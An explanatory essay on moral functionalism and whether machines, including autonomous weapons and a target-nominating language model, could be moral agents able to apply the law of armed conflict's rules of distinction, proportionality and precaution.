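# Moral functionalism and artificial moral agency: whether machines can apply ethical judgement in war

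## Moral agents, autonomous weapons and the judgements war requires

Artificial moral agency is the idea that a machine could itself act rightly or wrongly, rather than being only a tool of the people who built or deployed it. This matters in practice because armed forces have weapons that can select and attack a target after a person has switched them on. Some philosophers hold that whether something has a mind depends on the processes inside it, not on what it is made of. Moral functionalism, the theory of Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit that moral terms get their meaning from their roles in a shared network of belief and practice, applies a similar idea to ethics. If views of this kind are right, being made of silicon does not in itself make a machine incapable of moral judgement. Two questions remain, which are whether a machine could judge well enough to kill lawfully and whether anyone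 should let it.

### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being whose actions others can judge right or wrong as its own. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it is also a moral agent. A healthy adult is both. A newborn is only a patient, because others can wrong it but it does no wrong when it scratches its mother's eye. A landslide that kills people is neither. An artificial moral agent is a machine that meets some stated standard for moral agency. These standards vary a good deal, so the phrase means little unless one knows whose standard is in use.

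The word "agent" has two senses in the debate over autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, take theirs from computer science, where an autonomous agent is roughly a system that can change its own internal state without another agent directly intervening. A program that runs on fixed rules can qualify. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reply that agency implies the ability to take responsibility for genuine choices, which is why courts treat children and the insane differently from other defendants. On that reading, only the machines of science fiction are agents. The moral dispute is about this second sense. Many weapons are agents in the first sense, but an argument that starts with that sense and ends with the second is invalid.

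### Functionalism about the mind

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever material realises it. A coin-operated turnstile has states that can be defined in this way. When it is locked, a push does nothing and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again, while another coin changes nothing. These rules fully describe what it is for a turnstile to be "locked". A ratchet, an electromagnet or an attendant who holds the gate shut by hand until somebody pays could all fill the role.

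Machine functionalism, the simplest version, treats a mind as an enormous table of the same sort, which gives an output and a next state for every combination of present state and input. For example, disturbed earth or a villager's warning may cause a driver to believe that a road is mined. Combined with her wish to stay alive, this belief makes her stop, and if she also believes that a friend is driving behind her, it makes her reach for the radio. Functionalists hold that whatever plays this role in a creature is its belief that the road is mined, and that circuits could in principle play it.

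Functionalists disagree about how to specify the role that defines a mental state. Analytic functionalists take it from ordinary talk about minds, with causes and effects that anyone can observe. Psychofunctionalists take it from scientific psychology and may describe it down to the neurons. A machine could easily fill a coarsely specified role, but perhaps only a brain could fill one specified neuron by neuron. One can therefore accept functionalism and still deny that any existing weapon has beliefs. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" allows us to say that a missile "wants" to reach a radar whenever this helps to predict its behaviour, but most functionalists also require inner states that function as beliefs and desires.

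### Why definitions of autonomous weapons differ

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026. A drone whose pilot chooses the target and fires by remote control is not an autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons do not have to contain any artificial intelligence.

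This is close to the American definition. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", including systems that an operator can override. Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard" view and say the International Committee of the Red Cross shares it. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

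Other governments have set a much higher threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve official definitions from 2012 to 2020. Britain's required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". France described weapons with no link to the chain of command, and added that they did not yet exist. China's 2018 list of features included being impossible to stop once started and killing regardless of conditions and targets. A state gives up little by renouncing such weapons. Britain declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, but Taddeo and Blanchard object that such declarations do not cover the weapons states are actually building. Lundgren and Wood record that Britain has since loosened its definition, though it is still stricter than the American one.

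Political convenience is only part of the explanation, because definitions also serve different purposes. General norms need a broad definition, while the legal review of a particular weapon needs detail about what it targets and how it works. But a broad definition can cover too much. Lundgren and Wood point out that the standard view includes landmines, missile interceptors and other weapons that are decades old. Taddeo and Blanchard exclude landmines, arguing that a landmine merely reacts to a footstep and pursues no goal. Their own definition requires that a weapon be able to change its internal states, and allows for one that also changes its own operating rules. Lundgren and Wood answer that no state could lawfully field such a weapon, because nobody could test it adequately beforehand, so the definition rules out lawful autonomous weapons when it should leave that question open. This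 criticism goes too far, because Taddeo and Blanchard make the rewriting of rules optional, and a program with fixed rules can change its internal states.

States have also long disagreed over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that want to keep it. The characterisation that a UN group of governmental experts adopted in September 2026 keeps the word, and covers a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), notes that earlier drafts had required the components to form a functionally integrated whole. Under the looser wording, one sensor might find a target, a program elsewhere confirm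 it and a third unit fire, and the parts could swap roles from one attack to the next. Sari worries about which components would then need legal review as weapons. The looser wording also makes it harder to ask whether "the machine" is a moral agent, since it may be unclear which machine is meant.

### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including what anyone may attack and how. Its main treaty text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but many of its rules bind all states as customary law.

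Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so they have to classify each person or object. Sometimes a uniform or a tank's outline is enough. But civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether someone is doing so can depend on the purpose of an act, which a camera can't record. Where there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Red Cross guidance from 2009 extends the presumption to doubt about whether a civilian has joined the fighting. Neither text quantifies how much doubt is enough, so even classifying targets requires a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

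A person who is surrendering or helpless from wounds is no longer a lawful target, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Identifying such people is a classification task too, but the right answer can change within seconds, and people surrender however they can. A soldier may raise his hands or wave a shirt. One who runs away has not surrendered, and one who lies still may be dying or taking aim.

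Proportionality instead requires a commander to weigh different kinds of value against each other. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Suppose that destroying a bridge will delay an enemy brigade by two days and will probably kill three people who live beneath it. Conscientious commanders can agree on those facts and on everyone's legal status and still disagree about whether the attack is proportionate, because lives and days of delay have no common unit and the law sets no rate of exchange between them.

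The duty to take precautions in attack requires both kinds of judgement, classification and weighing. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected or the harm excessive. Verifying the target is classification. Deciding what is feasible requires weighing, because another ten minutes of watching may use up fuel, lose the element of surprise or lead to the deaths of the attacker's own soldiers.

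### Two people digging beside a road

A drone's thermal camera might show two adults digging at night in a farming district, beside a road that military convoys use. They may be planting a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch.

A good human judge would first look at whether the hole is a short pit or a long trench, and whether it joins a channel that leads to a field. She would check whether the two people are carrying anything besides tools, such as a drum or a coil of wire, and whether they crouch when headlights appear or carry on. She would also want facts that are not in the picture. In many dry places farmers irrigate at night, to lose less water to the heat or because their turn at the canal comes then. She would need to know whether farmers do so here, whether there is a curfew that people observe, and when the next convoy is due.

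If the diggers are farmers, they are not lawful targets, whatever the military advantage of killing them. The judge therefore cannot decide whether to attack by multiplying the chance of a bomb by the number of soldiers it might kill and comparing the result with two lives. Proportionality concerns harm to other people, such as a family asleep in a hut twenty metres away, and comes in only once she has good grounds to think that the two are planting a bomb. Even then, she has alternatives to compare. She could hold the convoy, send a patrol at dawn, or wait until the pair leave and have engineers look at the hole. Each has drawbacks, but none would kill the two if they turned out to be farmers.

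She must also doubt her own confidence. Suppose a system flags 95 per cent of real bomb-planters and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of farmers, and one in fifty such scenes really shows a bomb being planted. In a thousand scenes, it will flag 19 of the 20 that show bomb-planters and 49 of the 980 that show farmers, so more than seven in ten flagged scenes will show farmers. A judge who knows the system's accuracy but not how common bombs are on that road cannot tell how likely a flagged scene is to show a bomb-planter. She must also keep doubting after she decides to fire, because if a first strike leaves one of the pair wounded and helpless, he is protected from a second, even if he was burying a bomb a minute before.

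### Competence, agency and delegation

Much of the argument about machines in war conflates three questions that the roadside case separates. The competence question is whether a machine's decisions match those that good moral judgement would produce. The agency question is whether the machine is a moral agent. The delegation question is whether people may hand lethal decisions to it.

Suppose the drone holds its fire, and the two people were farmers clearing a ditch. The drone got the answer right, but it may have followed a crude rule, such as never firing on anyone digging within fifty metres of a canal, that works in this valley and would fail in the next. Even if it were right in every valley, that alone would not make it a moral agent. Had it fired, people would have blamed the commander or the manufacturer, and it is unclear whether blaming the drone would have made sense. A functionalist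 may answer that a moral agent is simply something that succeeds over a wide enough range of cases through inner states that play the roles of moral belief and concern. Even if that is right, success alone would not establish agency, and someone would still have to show that the drone has those inner states. Moral agents can also judge badly, and a tired soldier who mistakes the farmers for bombers is still a moral agent.

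Even if the drone is a moral agent, it does not follow that anyone may leave the decision to it. A nineteen-year-old conscript on his first night is a moral agent, but a commander would be reckless to give him sole authority over strikes on that road. Being answerable for a decision, being fit to make it and being authorised to make it are different things. Some objections to delegation would remain even if the machine performed perfectly. Taddeo and Blanchard treat distinction and proportionality as operational requirements that a better machine might one day meet. They treat separately the claim that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity, because that claim does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is.

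People can also defend delegation while denying that machines are agents at all. Israel told the Geneva talks in 2018 that weapons should not be thought of as "deciding" anything, because humans always decide to use them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN experts' draft of December 2025, placed legal obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". US Department of Defense policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that leaves open whether the machine is an agent. On this approach, the officer who sends the drone over the road is responsible for whatever it does there. It is fair to hold her responsible only if she had good reason to expect the drone to distinguish a ditch from a bomb, or to hold its fire when it could not.

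## Moral functionalism and what it implies for machines

Moral functionalism extends analytic functionalism from words such as "belief" and "pain" to moral words. In *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995), Jackson and Pettit defended it as a form of cognitivism, the view that calling an act right or fair expresses a belief. Non-cognitivists think it expresses only a feeling or desire. If they are right, a machine without feelings or desires could not make a moral judgement. But if moral judgements are beliefs, functionalism about the mind leaves room for a machine to make them.

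### The shared network of moral belief

Ordinary people share a large body of moral belief, which Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, call folk morality. They divide it into three kinds of clause. Input clauses, such as that killing is typically wrong or that inflicting suffering is bad, connect situations described without moral words to moral verdicts. Internal role clauses connect one moral verdict to another. For example, most people accept that the best available act is always permissible, even if they deny that it is always obligatory. Output clauses connect moral belief to conduct. For example, people who come to believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to stop. Philosophers dispute how close this last connection is. Some hold that nobody can believe an act is obligatory without being at least inclined to do it, while others hold only that people often do what they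 believe they ought to.

To support the claim that these clauses give moral words their meaning, Jackson and Pettit point to the way philosophers argue about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics object that it would sometimes permit punishing the innocent, that it demands the best act however great the sacrifice, and that nobody could live by it. The first objection concerns input clauses, the second internal role clauses, and the third output clauses. Jackson and Pettit think the argument would be over if utilitarians answered all three convincingly, because they would have shown that maximising happiness satisfies the clauses that define "right".

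An opponent can agree that the argument would be over but give a different explanation of why. Considered judgements may be our best evidence about which acts are right without fixing what the word "right" means. Two people who argue about whether killing outside self-defence is always impermissible seem to mean the same thing by "impermissible", whoever wins. Jackson and Pettit reply by asking what else could fix the meaning. An intention to use the word as other people do is not enough, because intentions can fail. G. E. Moore thought that moral words pick out special properties which no other words can capture, but then it is hard to explain how two speakers, let alone an English speaker and a Croatian one, pick out the same property. This is a fair challenge to rival theories, but it does not show which clauses belong to the meaning of a moral word and which are only widely held opinions.

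### Defining rightness by its role

The network seems to define moral words by means of other moral words, which would be circular. Jackson and Pettit avoid this with a method that David Lewis developed from the work of Frank Ramsey. One writes the whole network as a single long sentence, T(M₁, …, Mₙ), in which each M is a moral term, and then replaces every moral term with a variable. The result, the "Ramsey sentence", states that there are properties x₁ to xₙ related to one another, to situations and to conduct in the ways the network requires. The definition of rightness follows:

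y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

Here ∃ means "there is", and xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness". To be right is to have whatever property fills the rightness role. The turnstile's states, "locked" and "unlocked", are likewise defined together, by what coins and pushes do.

A toy morality with two moral words needs one clause of each kind:

1. Killing someone who threatens nobody is wrong.
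2. An act is right exactly when it is not wrong.
3. People who believe that an act is wrong tend not to do it.

The variable x₁ replaces wrongness, and x₂ replaces rightness. A right act can then be defined without moral words. An act is right if and only if there are two properties, x₁ and x₂, such that (1) killing someone who threatens nobody has x₁, (2) an act has x₂ exactly when it lacks x₁, (3) people who believe an act has x₁ tend not to do it, and (4) the act in question has x₂.

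The next step is to find properties that fit the formula. "Happening on a Tuesday" cannot be x₁, since people also kill on other days and nobody avoids an act because of the weekday. "Seriously harming someone who threatens nobody" fits, with its absence as x₂. But in a law-abiding village where the law forbids killing harmless people and allows creditors to beat their debtors, "being against the law" fits too. Beating a harmless debtor is wrong if x₁ is serious harm and right if x₁ is illegality. The formula requires only that some suitable pair exist, so it makes the beating both right and wrong. Adding a clause that some lawful acts are wrong would exclude illegality.

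The full network has far more clauses than this, but the same problem might remain. Van Roojen (1995), in *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit*, reads the original theory as requiring a unique property for each role, and asks whether there is one and what justifies the requirement. There may also be nothing that fills the roles. J. L. Mackie thought so, and concluded that no act is really right or wrong. Jackson and Pettit would rather relax a clause or two, much as physicists kept the term "atom" after learning that atoms could be split.

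On this theory, a machine could respond to rightness without having any moral concepts. In the toy case, a drone that reliably avoided serious harm to harmless people would be avoiding wrong acts, even if its software had no category for wrongness. That would help answer the competence question but not the agency question.

### What the non-moral facts settle

Nearly all moral philosophers accept that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, meaning that two situations alike in every non-moral respect are also alike morally. Jonathan Dancy, a leading critic of moral principles, accepted this in 1993, according to *Naturalism and Normativity*.

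Jackson and Pettit, in *Comments On Van Roojen*, derive a stronger conclusion from it. Every possible world in which a moral claim such as "this strike was wrong" is true can be described fully in non-moral terms, and these descriptions can be joined with "or" into one long claim. If the moral claim is true, one of the descriptions must be true. Conversely, if one of the descriptions is true, the moral claim must be true, because otherwise two worlds would be alike in every non-moral respect but differ morally. So the moral claim and the long non-moral one are true in exactly the same circumstances. Jackson and Pettit admit that this does not prove that moral properties are descriptive properties. A triangle is equilateral exactly when it is equiangular, yet some philosophers count these as two properties.

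Horgan and Timmons (1992) insist in *Troubles on moral twin earth* that supervenience itself also needs explaining. Moral functionalists can offer an explanation. If being right just is having the property that fills a certain role, and one can specify that role without moral words, then the non-moral facts determine which acts are right.

Receiving only non-moral information therefore does not bar a machine in principle from reaching correct moral verdicts, but this guarantees very little in practice. The long non-moral claim describes entire worlds, including how people feel and how they would respond to things that never happen. It is too long to use and full of irrelevant detail. That is partly why both sides in the dispute over moral principles agree that such a claim is not a principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports.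 A thermal image captures almost none of this information. Two identical images of people digging beside a road can call for opposite verdicts because only one of the holes has a bomb in it. Supervenience still holds, because the scenes differ in ways the images don't show.

Folk morality is an unreliable guide because some of it embodies attitudes that people ought to give up and some of it is inconsistent. For example, when people consider variations on the trolley problem, in which one can save several people from a runaway tram at the cost of another person's life, their first responses often conflict. Jackson's 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics* therefore distinguishes folk morality from mature folk morality, the theory people would converge on after removing these faults. Jackson and Pettit think the mature theory should define moral words. They hope there is only one such theory,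 but allow that reflection might end with several consistent theories that agree on most things and give some moral words slightly different meanings. Some apparent moral disagreements would then be merely verbal.

A machine that perfectly reproduced today's moral verdicts would also reproduce the mistaken ones. People cannot label training examples with the verdicts of a morality they have not yet reached.

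### Whether right acts share a pattern

People learn moral words largely from examples. Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that this would be impossible unless right acts shared some feature that could be described without moral words. Their opponents are particularists, who deny that principles can capture morality. On one version of that view, right acts share no such feature.

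The chapter opens with somebody who hears that an act broke a promise, and judges it wrong. She learns that breaking the promise was the only way to save a life, and changes her mind. Then she learns that many more people died as a result, and returns to her first verdict. She bases each judgement on non-moral facts. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out this argument. People have finite minds and meet a finite number of examples, yet they apply "right" correctly to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common, people could not use them to judge the next case. The best explanation is that people pick up a shared pattern, even if they cannot state it.

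The pattern need not be a single feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games are related only by overlapping resemblances, as members of a family are. One game may share a feature F₁ with a second, the second may share F₂ with a third, and the third may share F₃ with a fourth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that all four have something in common, because each has F₁ or F₂ or F₃.

Tsu is not persuaded, and collects other explanations of how people learn moral concepts. Jay Garfield objects that people could learn a pattern only if it were fairly short and clear, and nobody has produced such a pattern even for the concept of a game. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn the features of typical examples, since they take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. Others think that people learn defaults with exceptions, so they assume that a bird called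 Tweety flies unless it turns out to be a penguin. According to John McDowell, competent speakers may share a way of life, including its interests and its sense of which things are alike. An outsider could repeatedly watch a Chinese man in colourful costume dance for his aged parents and still not understand why it counts as filial piety.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's second argument is that words apply to things because of how the things are. People who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who oppose contraception as unnatural have to explain why they wear spectacles. If right acts had no common pattern, such demands for consistency would make no sense. Tsu replies that people apply "jade" consistently to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. That example is weaker than he needs, because "jadeite or nephrite" is a short list that anybody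 can learn, whereas moral words apply to endless new cases. But he is right that the argument needs some standard for which similarities count.

This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to teach a machine morality from data. If the pattern exists, a learner might find it even if nobody has written it down. The argument therefore does not establish codifiability, the claim that rules can capture moral judgement completely. Garfield's doubt about complicated patterns has less force against a large neural network than against a person. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that learning from evaluative feedback underlies systems as different as language models and game-playing programs, and that their success answers the old objection that such gradual learning is too limited. He is writing about learning in general, not about morality. Even if Rosch's account or the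 one about defaults is correct, a machine could learn typical features and defaults too.

Any finite set of examples fits more than one pattern. Philosophers illustrate this with the invented colour word "grue", which applies to things that look green if examined up to today and to things that look blue if examined later. Every green thing examined so far is both green and grue. People agree about how to extend a pattern to new cases because they find the same similarities natural, and a machine may not. A system trained on officers' decisions might therefore learn the crude rule of never firing near a canal. On McDowell's account, a machine that does not share human interests would also have to predict from outside what people will find cruel or treacherous. Large records of human judgement may make such predictions quite good, but they are least likely to help with cases unlike any in the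 record.

### Danielson's rational agents and Howard and Muntean's learners

Jackson and Pettit analyse moral language. Other writers have used the name "moral functionalism" for accounts of what an artificial moral agent would have to do. In his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*, Peter Danielson took rational cooperation to be the essential requirement. Don Howard and Ioan Muntean call his position "rational moral functionalism" in the notes to *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017). Danielson's agents keep their promises and restrain themselves, but they share the benefits of cooperation only with other rational agents. Corporations, institutions and programs can qualify as well as people, because all that matters is how they interact. He argued that constraints such as keeping a promise are rational and that programmers can build them into artificial agents.

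Howard and Muntean object that rationality cannot be a complete guide to morality, since an egoist and a utilitarian can both be rational. War is a harder test, because a wounded enemy has nothing to offer in return for mercy, and Danielson's condition gives an agent no obvious reason to show him any.

Howard and Muntean propose a "moral dispositional functionalism" as an alternative. Their artificial agent learns moral patterns from data about human behaviour and acquires dispositions, much as a person acquires virtues. Earlier designers had mostly tried to supply rules for action. Howard and Muntean illustrate the idea with a small neural network they built. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, has since proposed another framework for artificial moral cognition that draws on virtue ethics.

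Howard and Muntean say that their model illustrates particularism. This is hard to reconcile with Jackson and Pettit's view, because a network that learns moral patterns needs patterns to learn, and the particularists whom Jackson, Pettit and Smith attack deny that there are any. The two positions are compatible only if "particularism" means doing without explicit rules. Howard and Muntean also concede that moral reasoning, and above all moral justification, is harder for any such model to capture than moral classification. An officer who asks why the drone did not fire wants the reasons that led to that decision, not a plausible story composed afterwards. Functionalism alone also does not determine which verdicts an engineer should aim for, since, as Howard and Muntean note, it can take rule-based, utilitarian and rights-based forms.

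### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical composition. If an Earthling and a Twin Earthling argue about whether "water" is H₂O, they don't really disagree, because they mean different liquids. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story to ethics. Suppose that on Earth the use of "wrong" tracks the bad consequences of acts, while on Moral Twin Earth it tracks breaches of duty, whatever the consequences. If a speaker from each planet argues about whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five, most people feel that the two really disagree, even though their words track different properties.

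Horgan and Timmons first used the case against Richard Boyd, who held that moral words refer to whatever natural properties causally regulate their use. They think it works against almost any theory that identifies moral properties with natural ones, and *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* applies it to Jackson's version. If the mature moralities of the two planets differ enough, then on Jackson's account "wrong" means something different on each, and the apparent disagreement is verbal.

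One response is to accept this result. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several critics who do, and Jackson and Pettit come close when they allow that some moral disagreements may be verbal. They add that similar networks leave room for real disagreement on many questions, and that every theory of moral language must allow that two people might mean different things by "right". Jorn Sonderholm has argued instead that the intuitions behind the thought experiment are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons dispute this in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

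Other philosophers look for a role that both moralities fill, such as meeting important human needs. Before the great voyages, people in the Americas ate maize, potatoes and game while people in Southeast Asia ate rice, fish and greens, and both diets met the need for nutrition. Perhaps "wrong" likewise refers on both planets to what frustrates human needs, in which case the disagreement is real. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) objects that the two moralities might meet human needs equally well. The inhabitants of the two planets would then go on disagreeing even if they knew all the facts, and the shared role would not favour either side. The debtor in the toy village presents the same problem on a small scale.

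A similar case could arise in practice if one army trained a machine on judgements that weigh outcomes, and an ally trained another on judgements that forbid certain acts outright. Both machines would mark some proposed strikes "wrong". If Jackson and Pettit are right, the word might not mean quite the same thing in each case, and a commander who relied on both machines would need to know which judgements each was trained on.

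### From the meaning of "right" to moral agents

Even if moral functionalism survives all these objections, it does not determine which things are moral agents. The formula defines a property of acts without defining which events are acts. A landslide can seriously harm people who threaten nobody, so the toy definition would make it wrong unless something outside the definition limited it to acts. The output clauses also presuppose agents, because they concern people who already have moral beliefs and act on them.

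A functionalist might reasonably add "moral agent" to the network and define it by its role, like the other terms. Whether a machine could fill that role would then depend on what people believe about agents, such as that a newborn does no wrong. If mature folk morality also included the claim that only creatures able to suffer can be guilty, a machine that could not suffer would not be a moral agent, however well it judged.

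To reach the conclusion that a machine is a moral agent, one needs something like the following argument:

1. Beliefs and desires are whatever states play certain roles, in any material.
2. The machine has states that play those roles, including beliefs that some acts are wrong.
3. Its concept of wrongness belongs to a network close enough to the human one to be about wrongness.
4. Anything that has such beliefs and acts on them is a moral agent.

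Jackson and Pettit's theory supports only the claim about the machine's concept. The claim about beliefs and desires is functionalism about the mind, which inspired their theory but does not follow from it. Someone who thinks minds are immaterial could still accept the theory's account of the word "right". Whether a given machine has the necessary states is an empirical matter.

The last premise is itself a functional theory of moral agency, since it makes moral agency depend on what a system can do. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have defended a well-known account of this type. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* distinguishes being an agent from being a moral agent, and connects moral agency with being accountable for what one does. Anyone who thinks that accountability requires consciousness, or the capacity to suffer punishment, can accept everything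 Jackson and Pettit say about moral words and still reject this premise.

### Whether a machine could meet the motivation clauses

The output clauses may be the hardest for a machine to satisfy, because they require moral belief to influence action. David Hume is usually credited with arguing that belief alone cannot influence action. Zangwill points out that this argument assumes internalism, the view that moral judgements inherently motivate. Externalists reject this view, so they can allow that a person or a machine might believe an act is wrong and not care.

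Jackson and Pettit try to satisfy both sides by distinguishing two ways of holding a moral belief. In van Roojen's summary, a person can hold one intellectually, by having the relevant concepts and using them to assent to a proposition. She can also hold it as a set of dispositions to treat similar cases alike, regard fairer options as more likely to be right, and want and choose the right option over others. Only the second way includes motivation.

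A language model's correct explanation of why soldiers may not shoot someone who is surrendering can show at most that the model has the intellectual kind of belief. Whether it has even that depends on whether it has concepts and beliefs at all. Engineers who connected the model to a weapon would have to find out whether the same judgement governed what the weapon did.

The list of dispositions does not mention feeling, and Jackson and Pettit reject Samuel Alexander's idea that obligation is a feeling akin to pain. They observe that people often act wrongly without a pang of conscience, and that such pangs do not motivate as pain does. The absence of guilt would therefore not prevent a machine from satisfying the output clauses. The list does mention wanting, however, so a functionalist still has to say when a machine's tendency to do something amounts to wanting to do it. In *Intelligent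 capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer start from a distinction between the dispositions of objects, such as the fragility of a glass, and the abilities of agents. A device that blocks a drone's weapon whenever its map marks a building as a hospital has a disposition, as the glass does, but this does not show that it has an agent's abilities.

A functionalist would expect a belief that it is wrong to attack hospitals to have many effects besides preventing such attacks. A drone that held this belief would look for a way to protect a convoy without attacking a hospital. It would hold its fire at an unmarked building if it could see patients on stretchers going in, whereas a device that only blocked strikes on mapped hospitals would not protect one that somebody had deleted from the map. The drone would also resist an instruction to relabel a hospital as a barracks, unless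 it had evidence that the building was one. In principle a machine could do all of this, and engineers could test whether it did.

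## Functional criteria for being a moral agent

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a far lower standard for moral agency than having moral beliefs and acting on them. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility for what it does. They call this "mind-less morality".

### Levels of abstraction

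Floridi and Sanders think that disputes about what counts as an agent remain unresolved because the parties do not say which features they are considering. They call a feature, together with its possible values, an observable, and they call a finite set of observables a level of abstraction. For example, three people might discuss the same second-hand car. One mentions its alarm and previous owner, another its engine and paintwork, and the third its running costs and resale value. Each describes the car at a different level, and none of them is mistaken.

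At any level, a system has a state, which is the set of current values of its observables, and transition rules, which determine what state can come next. The turnstile's rules about coins and pushes are transition rules. Hiding an observable can change how a system appears. Someone who could see the turnstile's arm but not the coins would think it sometimes unlocked itself.

A system is an agent at a given level if it meets three criteria there:

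- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without a stimulus from outside.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change its transition rules.

Floridi and Sanders illustrate adaptability with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It has about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, containing coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. To choose each move, the operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position. He removes the beads Menace played if it loses and adds more of them if it draws or wins, and after enough games it stops losing.

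Someone who watches Menace play a single game cannot see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is adaptive and counts as an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes and read the instructions sees only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

### From agents to moral agents

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such actions. They imagine a camera recording two agents, H and W, one human and one artificial, looking after hospital patients. Both monitor a patient's health, make decisions and revise their methods when a treatment fails. H kills a patient and W cures one. They argue that if the recording does not reveal which agent is human, a viewer who accepts one as a moral agent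 must accept the other.

This works only if the camera shows everything relevant, and someone who thinks moral agency requires intentions will object that it leaves those out. Floridi and Sanders answer that nobody has guaranteed access to another's intentions, and that intentions matter only later, when people ask who deserves blame. But courts infer intentions from messages, purchases and earlier conduct, which are all observable. A functionalist could include such evidence in the level of abstraction without claiming direct access to anyone's mind.

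To separate good agents from evil ones, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function, f, which combines the values of the observables into a single value. An agent is good if this value never exceeds an agreed tolerance, τ:

f(o₁, …, oₙ) ≤ τ at all times

An agent is evil if at least one of its actions breaks the threshold. For a hospital thermostat that responds to patients' condition, the function f might measure the distance between their actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, it might be the percentage of messages it misplaces.

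Suppose f is the percentage of a weapon's strikes that hit somebody who is not a lawful target, and the tolerance is 2 per cent. The weapon hits a farmer on its first strike and makes no mistake in the next 199, so its error rate falls from 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The weapon counts as evil if counting starts at the first strike, but as good if it starts at the hundredth. The law of distinction also does not allow a quota of such mistakes. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people must set the tolerance by ethical judgement. A machine can therefore be "good" in their sense without being able to judge what the tolerance should be.

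### A landmine, a loitering munition and a language model

When the criteria are applied to three military systems, the result depends heavily on the level at which each system is observed. At the operator's level, one sees a system's inputs and outputs over many hours or uses. At the engineer's level, one also sees the mechanism, the program and the stored data.

A pressure mine is interactive at both levels, because a footstep sets it off and the blast affects its surroundings. It never changes state without a trigger, and it never learns. A self-destruct timer would make it autonomous at both levels, since the clock runs regardless of outside events, but the mine would still not adapt.

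A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. One might inspect every sun-warmed rock during its first hour, ignore rocks after that, and move from one leg of its search to the next without a prompt. Its operator would see a machine that meets all three criteria, but its engineer would see code that counts the warm objects that turn out to be rocks and skips such objects once the count reaches ten. That code has not changed, so the munition is not adaptive.

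The third system is a language-model agent that reads intercepted messages and nominates targets, which officers approve or reject. It works through the night unprompted, and after officers reject several nominations that rested only on a shared telephone, it stops making nominations of that kind, so the officers see an agent. The engineers see a program that saves the rejections in a file and adds the file to the model's input. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, do not change. The system's autonomy also depends on where the engineers draw its boundary. The model computes only when another program calls it, but the model and that program together start work by themselves.

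| System | Operator's level | Engineer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Interactive; not an agent | Interactive; not an agent |
| Loitering munition | Meets all three criteria; an agent | Interactive and autonomous; not an agent |
| Target-nominating language model | Meets all three criteria; an agent | Interactive, and autonomous if the scheduling program is included; not an agent |

The munition and the language model can both contribute to wrongful deaths, so they are also moral agents at the operator's level. Not all moral agents in this sense are autonomous weapons, or vice versa. The language model is not an autonomous weapon, because officers approve each attack. The mine is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not a moral agent.

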